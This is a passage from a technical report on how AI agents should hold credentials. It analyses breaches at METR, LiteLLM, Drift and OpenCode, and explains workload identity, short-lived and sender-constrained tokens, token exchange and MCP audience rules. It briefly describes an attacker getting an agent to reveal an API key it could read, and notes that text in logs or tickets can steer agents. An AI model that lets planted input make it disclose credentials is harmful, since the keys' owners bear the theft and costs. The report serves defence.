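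METR doesn't say whether other people or agents used the same key. If they did, METR would probably have noticed the theft sooner with a separate key for this researcher's agents, because $29,000 a day is easier to see against one project's usage than against everything METR runs. If the key was already separate, nobody was watching it closely enough. Either way, someone would have needed a figure for the project's normal usage, and METR doesn't mention one.

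The agent could reveal the key only because it could read it. A credential broker would have kept the key out of the agent's reach, so asking the agent for it would have failed. But the attacker also controlled the server and could have sent requests through the broker, just as the agents did. The broker would probably still have helped, because the theft would have depended on that one server and ended when METR switched it off.

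### LiteLLM: many keys in one place

LiteLLM is a gateway to language models. An agent sends its requests to LiteLLM in one format, and LiteLLM passes each one to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider with that provider's key. Developers can run it as a separate server or build it into their own programs, and many install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of code packages.

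Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to the compromise on 19 March of Trivy, a scanner that checks software for security problems. LiteLLM ran Trivy during the automated process that tests and publishes its new versions. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three contributing factors: all the steps in the process shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there as fixed secrets, and LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a version it had checked. They believe the tampered scanner read the publishing credentials.

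On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the company's release process. PyPI accepted them as LiteLLM's own. The malicious code was only in the packages, never in the project's main source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, remote-login keys and anything in environment variables, then encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`. That address looks official but doesn't belong to LiteLLM, so someone reading a log of outgoing traffic could easily have missed it.

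A programming mistake exposed the attack. The malware kept starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed, and Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed it otherwise. FutureSearch, which published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), was the first to report the malware to PyPI.

The published accounts disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to British health organisations, lists upload and quarantine times almost three hours apart. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package between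 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for damage, so a firm that relied on the 40-minute figure might wrongly think it was safe.

The download counts also differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, about 1,000 a minute. PyPI counted over 119,000 in a longer period, about 800 a minute. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one company's automated systems may download a package many times in an hour.

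Hartman, an instructor at the security training company SANS, gives a much larger figure in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. He writes that the wider campaign, which included the LiteLLM attack, affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. He doesn't give a source, and the first-hand accounts from PyPI and LiteLLM don't support the estimate because they don't say how many credentials the attackers obtained.

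Hartman also argues that the attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrates long-lived credentials in one place. The incident helps his case for a credential broker, which he is proposing as an internet standard, but the facts support only part of his argument. The attackers got in through LiteLLM's publishing process, not through a customer's store of model keys. LiteLLM says that customers who ran the gateway's official container image (a ready-made package with fixed versions of all its parts) were unaffected. A gateway installed from PyPI in those hours could have lost the keys it held, but nobody has published a count of such gateways.

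LiteLLM's own release process is better evidence of the harm caused by keeping secrets together. The security scanner didn't need the password for publishing releases, and could read it only because every step shared one environment. A fault in the scanner therefore compromised software that people install 15 to 20 million times a week. The same problem recurred on each affected computer, where the malicious code could collect any secrets that the machine's programs had left accessible.

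The breach of OpenCode Console on 16 October 2026 is closer to what Hartman has in mind. The service stores its users' keys for several model providers. After the breach, users reported unauthorised charges of between a few hundred and more than a thousand dollars, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode told users the day after the breach to cancel and replace their keys. It has not disclosed how the attackers got in, so it is unclear which protection failed.

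The missing controls are clearer for LiteLLM than for the other incidents because the company listed the causes itself, although Mandiant was still investigating when the two executives wrote the list. Pinning Trivy to a safe version would have kept the tampered scanner out, and running it in a separate environment would have prevented it from reaching the publishing credentials. LiteLLM has since begun to do both. It is also moving to short-lived credentials through PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, which also lets users check whether a release came from the project's normal process.

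Users could also have protected themselves. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. It recommends pinning versions in advance or refusing any release less than, say, three days old. Either would have been enough here, since the bad versions were gone within hours. But a waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises making exceptions for those.

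### Where the three cases meet and part

Salesforce, the model provider and PyPI each accepted a genuine credential. The weak point was where the credentials were stored, which was Drift's cloud environment, a researcher's server and LiteLLM's publishing process, respectively. The accounts of these storage problems come from the organisations that had them. The evidence linking a theft to a particular missing control is strongest for LiteLLM, whose executives name the causes, and weakest for Drift.

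Drift had a separate identity, which helped investigators find the thief's actions and helped Salesloft cut off the right connections. At METR, a separate key with a known level of normal use might have revealed the theft within days. LiteLLM's publishing credential was separate in name, but any program in the shared environment could use it and pass as LiteLLM.

The time available to respond also varied widely. At METR's average rate, an alarm after an hour would have limited the loss to about $1,200. At Cloudflare, an alarm an hour after the bulk export began would have been far too late, because the data was gone within minutes. The only good opportunity to catch the attacker was in the preceding days, when they were using a chat tool's account to count users and check API limits. The malicious LiteLLM code needed even less time on each computer, because it ran as soon as someone installed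 the package.

Stopping the thieves was simple where one party controlled the credentials. METR had one key to cancel, and Salesloft invalidated the stolen OAuth tokens centrally. But where customers had connected Drift with an API key, Salesloft had to ask each of them to cancel the key at the other service. Cloudflare went further than its suppliers had asked by disconnecting every outside program from its Salesforce system, not only Drift, and replacing the credentials for all its internet services, because it could not be sure what the thief had learned from the stolen cases. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the bad versions to treat every credential on the affected machine as stolen.

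## How should each agent hold its own credentials?

In all three incidents, thieves stole credentials that a program had stored in a form anyone could copy. A firm can make stolen copies much less useful by replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens wherever it can, and by keeping both out of the agents' reach. Before issuing any credential, the firm has to decide what it should identify.

### One identity for what?

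"The invoice agent" can mean a type of agent, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. It can also mean an instance, which is one running copy of that type, or even the work that one copy does on a single bill. The choice has a large effect on the number of identities. Suppose the firm runs 20 copies of each of its three agents, each copy handles 100 tasks a day, and every task uses all three external services:

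| One identity for each | Identities | Credentials at three services |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type | 3 | 9 |
| Running instance | 60 | 180 |
| Task | 6,000 a day | 18,000 a day |

Finer identities give better attribution and let the firm cut off access more narrowly. If an intruder takes over one of the 20 copies of the invoice agent, and the copies share one identity for their type, the log can't show which copy made a bad payment, and cancelling the shared key stops all supplier payments. If each instance has its own identity, the firm can shut out that copy and leave the other 19 working. An identity for each task would also show which bill the copy was working on.

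But somebody has to store, review and eventually cancel every permanent credential, and a long list of them is easy to neglect. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for each human identity. The non-human category covers programs of every kind.

Published advice differs on how agents should hold credentials. GovTech's control 0030, reproduced in LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, calls for a unique identity for each agent instance that the firm can track and revoke without affecting other agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated role (a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily) for each agent type. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has left the matter open, and its *Accelerating the Adoption of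 Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether the details of an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task.

A firm can largely satisfy both GovTech and AWS by separating permanent accounts from temporary credentials. It opens one account per agent type at each service, which makes nine accounts for people to manage. Software then issues each running copy its own short-lived credential, labelled with the copy's name, so nobody has to register copies individually. AWS recommends putting such labels in the names of its temporary sessions, including the parent agent's name when one agent starts another.

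This works less well if the external service doesn't record the label, because its log then shows only the agent's type and the service may be unable to block a single copy. That hardly matters for the research agent, but the invoice agent moves money, so it may be worth paying for a separate account for each copy or small group of copies. Agents of the same type also need separate accounts if they have different permissions or owners.

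### Registering the agent

The first step is an entry in a central register. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, recommends that one system issue and track all agent identities along with their permissions. The firm can then see which agents it has and remove identities that it no longer needs. An entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

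```
name:      invoice-agent
owner:     accounts payable (contact: head of payments)
runs as:   spiffe://firm.example/agents/invoice
acts for:  itself
payments:  payout.create, up to 5,000.00 each
database:  supplier.read
model:     text generation, up to 40.00 a day
review:    every 6 months
```

IMDA wants each identity linked to an accountable party, which may be a department, a human user or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't be held responsible for a wrong payment, so its own entry should link to a person or a department. Listing both a department and a person helps if the person leaves.

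AWS suggests naming agents' roles in a fixed pattern, such as `agent-role-` followed by the agent's name, and adding a tag that marks the role as an agent's. The tag doesn't appear in every kind of log entry, so AWS advises investigators to search by name first. It also recommends an organisation-wide rule that stops any role with the agent tag from taking on a role meant for people, so that an engineer can't let an agent borrow an employee's access to AWS.

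### Proof from the platform

A program needs a way to prove that it is the registered invoice agent. If the firm gives it a password, the password becomes another secret in a settings file. Workload identity avoids this by relying on the platform that runs the workload (a program running on a server). The platform can check which program it is running and issue it a credential on that basis.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. For the invoice agent, SPIRE works as follows:

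1. The server that runs the agent proves its own identity to a central SPIRE server, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
2. The agent's program asks a SPIRE process on the same machine for an identity. It doesn't send a password.
3. That process finds out from the operating system which program is asking and which user account it runs under. It can also check which packaged version of the software is running.
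4. If the details match the register, the program receives a private key and a certificate in the name `spiffe://firm.example/agents/invoice`. The certificate might last an hour, and the program collects a new one before it expires.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers, has a similar feature called service accounts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a separate service account for every agent, with short-lived tokens that each work at only one destination. It also advises against using the default account and against giving tokens to programs that don't need them.

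SPIRE can't distinguish the three agents if they all run in one process under one user account, so each needs at least its own user account or its own container, an isolated package in which a program runs. The proof also doesn't cover what the program is about to do. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", so an intruder who controls the invoice agent from inside gets the same certificate as the agent.

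The payment company doesn't run the firm's platform, so it needs a reason to accept the proof. Identity federation, in which one organisation accepts identities issued by another, provides that reason. The firm registers its identity server with the payment company once, along with the names of the agents that may connect. When the invoice agent needs access, it sends a statement signed by the identity server. The payment company checks the signature against the server's public key, looks up the agent's name, and returns a short-lived token of its own. The two companies don't need to exchange a permanent secret.

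Amazon, Microsoft and Google all support this for their clouds, where Podala Narasimha recommends it over static keys. PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which LiteLLM is adopting after being compromised, uses the same method. A payment company may well not offer it.

### One payment by the invoice agent

Suppose the payment company does support federation. A supplier has sent a bill for 1,900.00, and copy number 7 of the invoice agent is ready to pay it. The lifetimes here are examples:

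| Time | Step | Credential lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The platform issues a certificate to the running copy, inv-07. | 1 hour |
| 14:02:38 | The model produces a call to the payout tool, and the agent's program sends it to the credential broker. | |
| 14:02:38 | The broker checks the program's certificate and compares the payment with the register. | |
| 14:02:39 | The firm's identity server gives the broker a signed statement naming invoice-agent. | 1 minute |
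| 14:02:39 | The payment company's login server exchanges the statement for an access token. | 5 minutes |
| 14:02:40 | The broker adds the token to the call. The payment service checks it and pays. | |
| 14:07:39 | The access token expires. | |

The access token contains roughly this:

```
issuer:    https://login.payments.example
account:   invoice-agent
session:   inv-07
audience:  https://api.payments.example
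scope:     payout.create
expires:   14:07:39
key:       fingerprint of the broker's key for invoice-agent
```

The audience line prevents the token from being used at the customer database, provided the database checks that line. The scope line doesn't permit refunds. GovTech gives the example of requesting `read:inventory` instead of `admin:*`, and recommends periodically checking existing tokens for permissions that have built up.

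A scope such as `payout.create` usually covers a payment of any size, so the broker also compares the amount with the 5,000.00 limit in the register. Podala Narasimha argues for such checks on every tool call. His example is Kubernetes, whose basic permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running but can't stop it from setting the number to zero.

The broker protects credentials only if agents can't get them another way. Podala Narasimha's network rules therefore let an agent reach little besides the gateway to the programs that hold the credentials. His sample rules do let the agent contact the model provider directly, so it would presumably need its own model key. METR lost this kind of key, so it would be safer to send model calls through the broker too.

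Amazon's AgentCore service keeps tokens in a vault, divided by agent and by user, so one agent can't fetch a token that belongs to another user. But once the agent's program retrieves its own tokens, other code in the same program might read them. That code has less to steal if a broker attaches the token to the agent's requests instead.

After the payment, the service and the broker each have a log entry:

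```
service: 14:02:40 payout.create 1900.00 account=invoice-agent session=inv-07 token=..9FE2 ip=203.0.113.20 result=ok
broker:  14:02:40 payout.create 1900.00 agent=invoice-agent instance=inv-07 task=bill-7731 token=..9FE2 result=ok
```

The broker's entry also includes the task, which the payment company has no reason to know. Both entries include only the end of the token, because a log file with complete tokens would be a target for theft.

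Short lifetimes help most when a thief has copied a token but no longer has access to the server. At METR's average rate of loss, a copied token with five minutes left would have been worth about $100. Short lifetimes help less if the thief controls the server and can request new tokens. They also help less if the thief works quickly. The intruder at Cloudflare could have finished the main export with one five-minute token.

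Shortening token lifetimes further would increase the load on the login server. If the server fails for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token stops working.

### Making a copied token useless

The last line of the sample token makes it a sender-constrained token. Each broker key consists of a private key, which the broker keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Only the private key can produce signatures that match the public one, so a service can test whether a caller has the private key without receiving it. Two internet standards describe how to tie a token to a key pair.

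RFC 8705, from 2020, uses mutual TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the service presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the caller also presents one and signs a digest of the messages exchanged to open the connection. The service checks that signature against the certificate's public key, then calculates the certificate's fingerprint and compares it with the one linked to the token.

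A thief who has only the token can't pass both checks. The thief could present the broker's certificate, which isn't secret, but couldn't produce a valid signature without the private key. With a different certificate, the thief could sign correctly, but the fingerprint wouldn't match. The thief also can't reuse an earlier signature, because the opening messages differ for every connection.

RFC 9449, from 2023, defines DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which signs each request instead of the connection. The broker sends a short signed message along with the token:

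```
method:      POST
address:     https://api.payments.example/payouts
time:        14:02:40
unique id:   e1f9...52
token hash:  fUHy...Xo
public key:  (the broker's)
```

The payment service checks that the signature matches the public key, that this key is linked to the token, and that the token hash matches the token it received. It also checks the method, the address and the time. The service rejects a copied token because the thief can't sign a new message for the next request.

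DPoP leaves a small gap because its signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount and the supplier's account number. Someone who copied both the token and a recent signed message could send a different payment to the same address within the short period the service allows. The service can prevent this by rejecting any signed message whose unique id it has already seen. It can also require each signed message to include a value the service recently issued, which stops an intruder from having messages signed in advance for later use.

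| What the thief has | Bearer token | Mutual TLS | DPoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The token and one signed message | Works | Fails | May work briefly at the same address |
| The token and the private key | Works | Works | Works |

Mutual TLS is stricter than DPoP, but it can be awkward to set up when a separate machine handles encryption in front of the service's application, because that machine has to pass on the certificate details. DPoP avoids this problem because it works inside ordinary web requests.

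Neither standard helps if the thief can copy the private key too, as the intruder in Drift's environment might have done. The firm can prevent copying by keeping the key in hardware that signs with it but doesn't release it. An intruder who controls the broker's machine can still get requests signed for as long as that control lasts. The larger practical problem is that the external service has to support one of these standards, and the firm can't add that support itself.

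### Services that offer only a static key

Many services offer only an API key. The firm can still use most of the same design, but the broker holds the key instead of requesting tokens. According to Otsuka and colleagues, HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing secrets, has accepted SPIFFE identities since version 1.21. A broker can use its SPIFFE identity to retrieve the key from Vault without a stored password.

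Each agent should have its own key, even if that requires a separate sub-account. If the service allows only one key per customer, the broker's log becomes the only record of which agent made a call. The payment service will log `firm-main` for every call, but the firm can look up the time of a call in the broker's log and see that the invoice agent made it.

The key should have the narrowest permissions the service offers. A spending limit also helps, because it caps losses even if nobody notices that the key was stolen. If METR had been able to limit its stolen key to $500 a day, three weeks of misuse would have cost at most $10,500, and the refused requests might have led someone to investigate. A limit that low would have suited only a key used for small experiments.

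IMDA advises firms to ask outside suppliers for scoped API keys, identity tokens for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide them, IMDA suggests finding another supplier, building the tool in-house, or keeping sensitive data away from the agent. According to IMDA's framework, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default restricts each agent built into another company's software to that software, so the agent can't act across MSD's other systems.

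### Rotation and revocation

Rotation means replacing a credential on a schedule. Short-lived tokens are replaced automatically, but replacing a static key takes some care. Ideally the service allows two keys at once, so the firm can create a new one, load it into the broker, confirm in the service's log that calls are using it, and then cancel the old one. Because the key is only in the broker, the firm doesn't have to update 20 copies of an agent.

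Rotating keys is a weak defence on its own. If the firm replaces a key every 90 days and nobody notices a theft, the stolen key works for 45 days on average.

In an emergency, the firm can stop new calls immediately by disabling the agent's entry in the broker. This doesn't affect a token that a thief has already copied, so the firm must also revoke the agent's tokens and static keys at the external services. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. This is another reason to keep lifetimes short. With the sample token, the delay is at most five minutes.

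GovTech recommends testing whether MCP servers check credentials on every request. After a successful login, the tester sends another request with an expired, revoked or missing credential, which the server should refuse. If the server accepts it, the server is relying on the earlier login, and revoking a credential may have no effect until the session ends.

### Does the broker become a single target?

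A broker that holds every credential is an obvious target, because anyone who takes it over can pay suppliers, issue refunds and read customer records. Hartman raised the same concern about LiteLLM.

The earlier example gives rough figures for the trade-off. With three keys in each agent's settings and a 5% chance of a leak from each agent, the expected loss was 0.45 agent-service pairs a year, and the chance of losing all nine is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If the firm moves the nine keys to a broker with a 1% chance of leaking, the expected loss falls to 0.09 pairs, but the chance of losing all nine rises to 1%, 80 times as high.

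So a broker reduces the average loss but makes the worst case more likely. If the broker is as likely to leak as an agent's settings (5%), the average loss doesn't improve.

A broker is likely to be safer because it doesn't read customers' messages or take instructions from a model, and it doesn't need to run downloaded tools. It can also be a small program that few people can change. But the 1% is invented, and there seem to be no published measurements to replace it. Podala Narasimha lists the gateway among the parts his design has to trust, but he reports no figures for attacks prevented and calls for such measurements.

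Running a separate broker for each agent makes it less likely that all the keys leak at once. With three brokers, each holding three keys and each with a 1% chance of leaking, the expected loss is still 0.09 keys, but the chance of losing all nine falls to one in a million if the brokers fail independently. If all three run the same software, a malicious update such as the one in the LiteLLM compromise could affect them together, so they should run pinned versions that the firm has checked.

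Other measures limit what an intruder can do with a captured broker. Where services support federation, the broker holds no permanent keys to steal, and the intruder's access ends soon after the firm shuts the broker down. The payment company can also enforce the 5,000.00 limit itself, so a larger payment fails even if the intruder has disabled the broker's checks. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes separating the broker from the program that carries out privileged operations, so that neither has full control.

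A broker is probably worthwhile for the firm with three agents if the firm uses short-lived tokens for most services and keeps only a few static keys. A firm with only static keys benefits less and should at least divide them among several brokers.

### What official guidance asks for

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* is the most explicit about separate identities. Its Control 0030 forbids agents to share credentials and accepts a service account, an API key or a certificate as an agent's identity. A firm that uses plain API keys can therefore comply, as long as each agent has its own. GovTech consulted Singapore's digital ministry and Cyber Security Agency on the framework.

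The framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sorts its controls into three levels. Organisations that use the framework must adopt the "cardinal" controls as written, may adapt the "standard" ones, and should apply the "best practice" ones to high-risk systems. The framework doesn't make these controls legal requirements.

IMDA's framework is broader and less strict. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework recommends that each agent have an identity that others can verify cryptographically, which an ordinary API key doesn't provide. The framework also recommends that permissions be narrow, limited to a period or session, and non-transferable. A bearer token can't make permissions non-transferable by itself. IMDA presents these points as best practices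 to consider while better standards are being developed.

The Cyber Security Agency published an addendum on securing agents in October 2025. Otsuka and colleagues report that the addendum lists identity spoofing as a threat and includes controls for authentication. The agency has since issued an advisory about autonomous agents such as OpenClaw. The advisory calls for dedicated credentials, regular rotation, and proxies that enforce the organisation's policies, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*. A credential broker with a register of permissions is one such proxy.

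AWS's document is vendor advice to customers, and much of it depends on Amazon's own products. AWS rates the risk of mixing agent and human identities as high and lists sharing a service account among several agents as a common mistake.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. NIST (2026) published the concept paper as a draft on 5 February and accepted comments until 2 April. In it, NIST asks how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, but doesn't answer the question. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session notice, reports more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST now offers a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and promises further material on a rolling basis.

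None of these documents is legally binding on a private firm, and Otsuka and colleagues found no US federal law on AI identity. A firm could still bind its suppliers to some of the documents' recommendations by writing them into contracts. IMDA recommends considering contract terms on security and data protection.

### Is an agent just another workload?

An engineer might object that none of this is specific to AI. Service accounts, SPIFFE, OAuth and secret stores existed before today's agents, and a payment company doesn't need to know whether a language model or an ordinary script triggered a call. On this view, a firm should treat its agents like its other programs and not wait for special standards.

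Otsuka and colleagues take the opposite position, arguing that existing identity systems have "collapsed" under the weight of agents and that agents need an infrastructure designed from first principles. They note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, and that anyone who has its weights can run many copies. However, in their own review of standards, they rate SPIFFE-based workload identity as ready for production. The gaps they find are mostly in permissions and delegation, so their evidence is compatible with the engineer's view about identifying a program.

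Podala Narasimha's design also supports much of the objection. It consists largely of existing tools for running ordinary programs on Kubernetes, although he notes that they weren't designed for agents. He adds to them because text in a log file or a support ticket can change an agent's next action. He therefore assumes that an attacker may control the agent completely, and he puts the credentials and the permission checks outside it. A firm has much less reason to trust an agent with its own key than to trust a well-tested script with one.

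IMDA also notes that existing systems usually set permissions in advance, while an agent may need different permissions as its task changes. It adds that these systems tend to treat each login as belonging to one individual, which doesn't fit an agent that works for several people with different rights or starts agents of its own.

The invoice agent avoids most of these problems because it pays suppliers on the firm's behalf and needs the same few permissions every day. A firm can set it up with existing tools. The support agent is harder to set up because it may act for a different employee or customer in each conversation. Its credential identifies the agent to the database but doesn't specify whose records the agent may see.

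## How can an agent act for a person without passing as that person?

A customer service employee with the account name j.lind asks the support agent why a customer's parcel is late. To answer, the agent has to read that customer's record. If it presents only its own credential, the database can identify the agent but not the employee it is working for. That could be j.lind, who looks after this customer, or a colleague who isn't allowed to see the record. If the agent uses j.lind's session instead, the database can apply her permissions but can't distinguish the agent's requests from her own. The request therefore has to identify both the agent and j.lind.

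*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to name both the person and the agent in one token. The agent can be any kind of program.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

In a token exchange, a program sends tokens that it already has to an authorisation server, the login server that issues tokens for a service, and gets a new token back. Suppose the database company accepts identities from the firm's own identity server. The lookup then works like this:

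1. j.lind logs in at the firm's identity server, which issues a short-lived token in her name. A field called `may_act` names the support agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The credential broker obtains a second token, which names the support agent.
3. The broker sends both to the database company's authorisation server, hers as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It also names the service it wants to call and the permission it needs.
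4. The authorisation server checks the request and issues an access token.
5. The broker attaches the new token to the agent's call, and the database returns the record.

The access token contains this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.database.example",
  "aud":   "https://api.database.example",
  "sub":   "j.lind@firm.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent@firm.example" },
  "scope": "record.read",
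  "exp":   1793614800
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field identifies the person, and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent acting for her. The other fields give the issuer, the audience, the permission, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

The standard requires the authorisation server to validate both incoming tokens, but the exact checks depend on the token type. For signed tokens like these, the server would check the signature, expiry time and audience. It can also use `may_act` to confirm that this agent may act for j.lind. The broker should also have to log in. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who has stolen a token could trade it for others.

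If the broker leaves out the actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which identifies j.lind but not the agent. Even when the server receives both tokens, it may omit the agent's name. The firm should therefore ask the database company to refuse any exchange by the firm's agents that lacks an actor token. The firm should also check a sample of the issued tokens for the agent's name.

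The database can now write this log entry:

```
10:15:02 record.read id=31882 user=j.lind actor=support-agent ip=203.0.113.20 result=ok
```

If j.lind had opened the record in her own browser, the entry would have no actor. The database company can also block the support agent without locking her out. All this depends on the database reading the `act` field. Token-checking software normally ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so an older service might accept the same token and record only j.lind.

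The entry also doesn't prove that j.lind asked for record 31882. She allowed the agent to act for her, and the agent chose the record. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers SUDP, a design that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of a single operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. Asking j.lind to approve every lookup would be tedious, but the method could suit a large refund.

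### What the call may do

j.lind and the support agent have different permissions at the database, and a call that the agent makes for her should have only those that both of them hold. Suppose j.lind may read, write and export records. The agent may read them and may draft replies, a permission that the database gives only to agents.

- E = {read, write, export}
- A = {read, draft}
- E ∩ A = {read}

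| Rule the database applies | What the call may do |
|---|---|
| The employee's permissions only (impersonation) | read, write, export |
| The agent's permissions only | read, draft |
| Everything that either party may do | read, write, export, draft |
| Only what both parties may do | read |

The last rule stops the agent from exporting records just because j.lind can. It also stops an employee with few permissions from getting around her limits by using an agent with more permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly defines a grant to an agent as part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. The token exchange standard doesn't calculate the intersection, so the authorisation server or the database has to do it.

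The same rule applies to individual records. If j.lind serves 400 customers and the agent may read the records of the 900 who have an open case, the call may reach only the records of customers in both groups, perhaps 30 people. The question about the parcel concerns one of them. A permission such as `record.read` is too coarse to limit the call to that customer's record, so the broker would have to compare the record number with the case.

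Group chats are harder because everyone in the channel sees the agent's answer, whoever asked the question. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output. In a channel with five employees, the agent could then use only the permissions that it and all five employees have. If a colleague without access to customer records joined, the agent could no longer read those records for that channel. South found no popular protocol for agents that several people share.

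### A token for one service

The `aud` field restricts the sample token to the customer database, so any other service that receives the token should refuse it. This restriction is especially important when an agent reaches the database through an MCP server, because that server handles the tokens the agent sends.

According to Model Context Protocol, the 28 July 2026 revision of the MCP specification requires an agent's program to name the MCP server in a `resource` field whenever it requests authorisation or a token. The MCP server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. When the server calls a service such as the database, it must use a separate token from that service's own authorisation server and must not forward the one it received. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, describes this revision as current as of September.

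Token passthrough breaks these rules, and it is banned for other reasons besides confused logs. The MCP server may be unable to read a token made for the database, and then it can't tell which agent is calling or limit each one separately. The database may also rely on the MCP server to validate the token, so neither might check it properly. Model Context Protocol adds that a server which only forwards requests today may need its own controls later, which are easier to add if the tokens were separate from the start.

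Developers have complained that the rule is hard to follow. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025), a blog post about the June 2025 version, objected that the specification forbade passthrough without providing a standard way for an MCP server to log in to the service behind it. As a result, even official implementations couldn't follow the rule. South had noted the same gap a month earlier and found that developers often filled it with custom code.

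The current revision specifies which token the MCP server must use, but how the server gets that token depends on the service. One way is token exchange, if the database company supports it. In the standard's first example, a front-end service exchanges the token it received for one that is valid at a back-end service for 60 seconds. If the database offers only a static key, the MCP server has to hold that key. The server's own log then records the names of the employee and the agent, but the database doesn't receive them.

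WorkOS finds that many implementations still leave out the `resource` field and the audience check, although the field has been compulsory since June 2025. The field has no effect if the authorisation server doesn't support it, and authorisation itself is optional in MCP. A firm can test a server by sending it a valid token issued for a different service, which the server should refuse.

The token's audience should be narrow as well. A token request may list several services and several permissions, and Jones and colleagues explain that it then covers every permission at every service. If an agent needs to read from the database and write to the payment service, a single request would also cover writing to the database and reading from the payment service. Two separate requests avoid this.

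### When the agent passes work to another agent

To answer j.lind, the support agent might ask the research agent to look through the customer's past orders. It sends the task along with a token whose audience is the research agent, and the broker exchanges that token for one that the database accepts. The new token has one `act` field inside another:

```
"sub": "j.lind@firm.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "research-agent@firm.example",
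  "act": { "sub": "support-agent@firm.example" }
}
```

The outer `act` names the research agent, which is the current actor, and the inner `act` names the agent that had the task before it. An MCP server that exchanges tokens can also join the chain. The outer `act` would then name the server, and the `act` fields nested inside it would name the agents.

The database may log the whole chain, but under the standard it may base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the database can't refuse this call on the grounds that the support agent is untrusted. The authorisation server can refuse on those grounds one step earlier, when the broker presents a token for exchange that still names the support agent as the current actor.

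This restriction can undo the intersection rule. Suppose the research agent may read and export, because it compiles reports. The only permission j.lind and both agents share is still {read}. But a database that considers only j.lind and the current actor allows {read, export}, so the call regains a permission that the support agent never had. The `scope` field prevents this as long as the authorisation server never issues a token with a wider scope than the one it receives. The standard mentions narrower tokens as a possibility but leaves the decision to each server's policy.

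South describes two newer token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let a holder make a more restricted copy of a token without contacting the issuer. An agent can add restrictions before passing the token on, and the next agent can't remove them. The cryptography can't correct a badly chosen initial scope, however, and some of the systems that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* surveys choose the scope by semantically matching the task to the available permissions.

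Chains are less reliable when they cross company boundaries. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) points out that the standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. One company's server could drop the support agent's name and still comply. The draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether the recipient can verify it. A firm may have good reason to disclose less, because a full chain would show a supplier how the firm's internal agents divide their work.

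### Withdrawing permission along a chain

If j.lind changes jobs in the middle of a task, the agents working for her should lose access to her customers. Token exchange doesn't ensure this, because the new token has no lasting connection to the old one. Jones and colleagues note that revoking the new token along with the old one may be desirable, but they leave this to each implementation.

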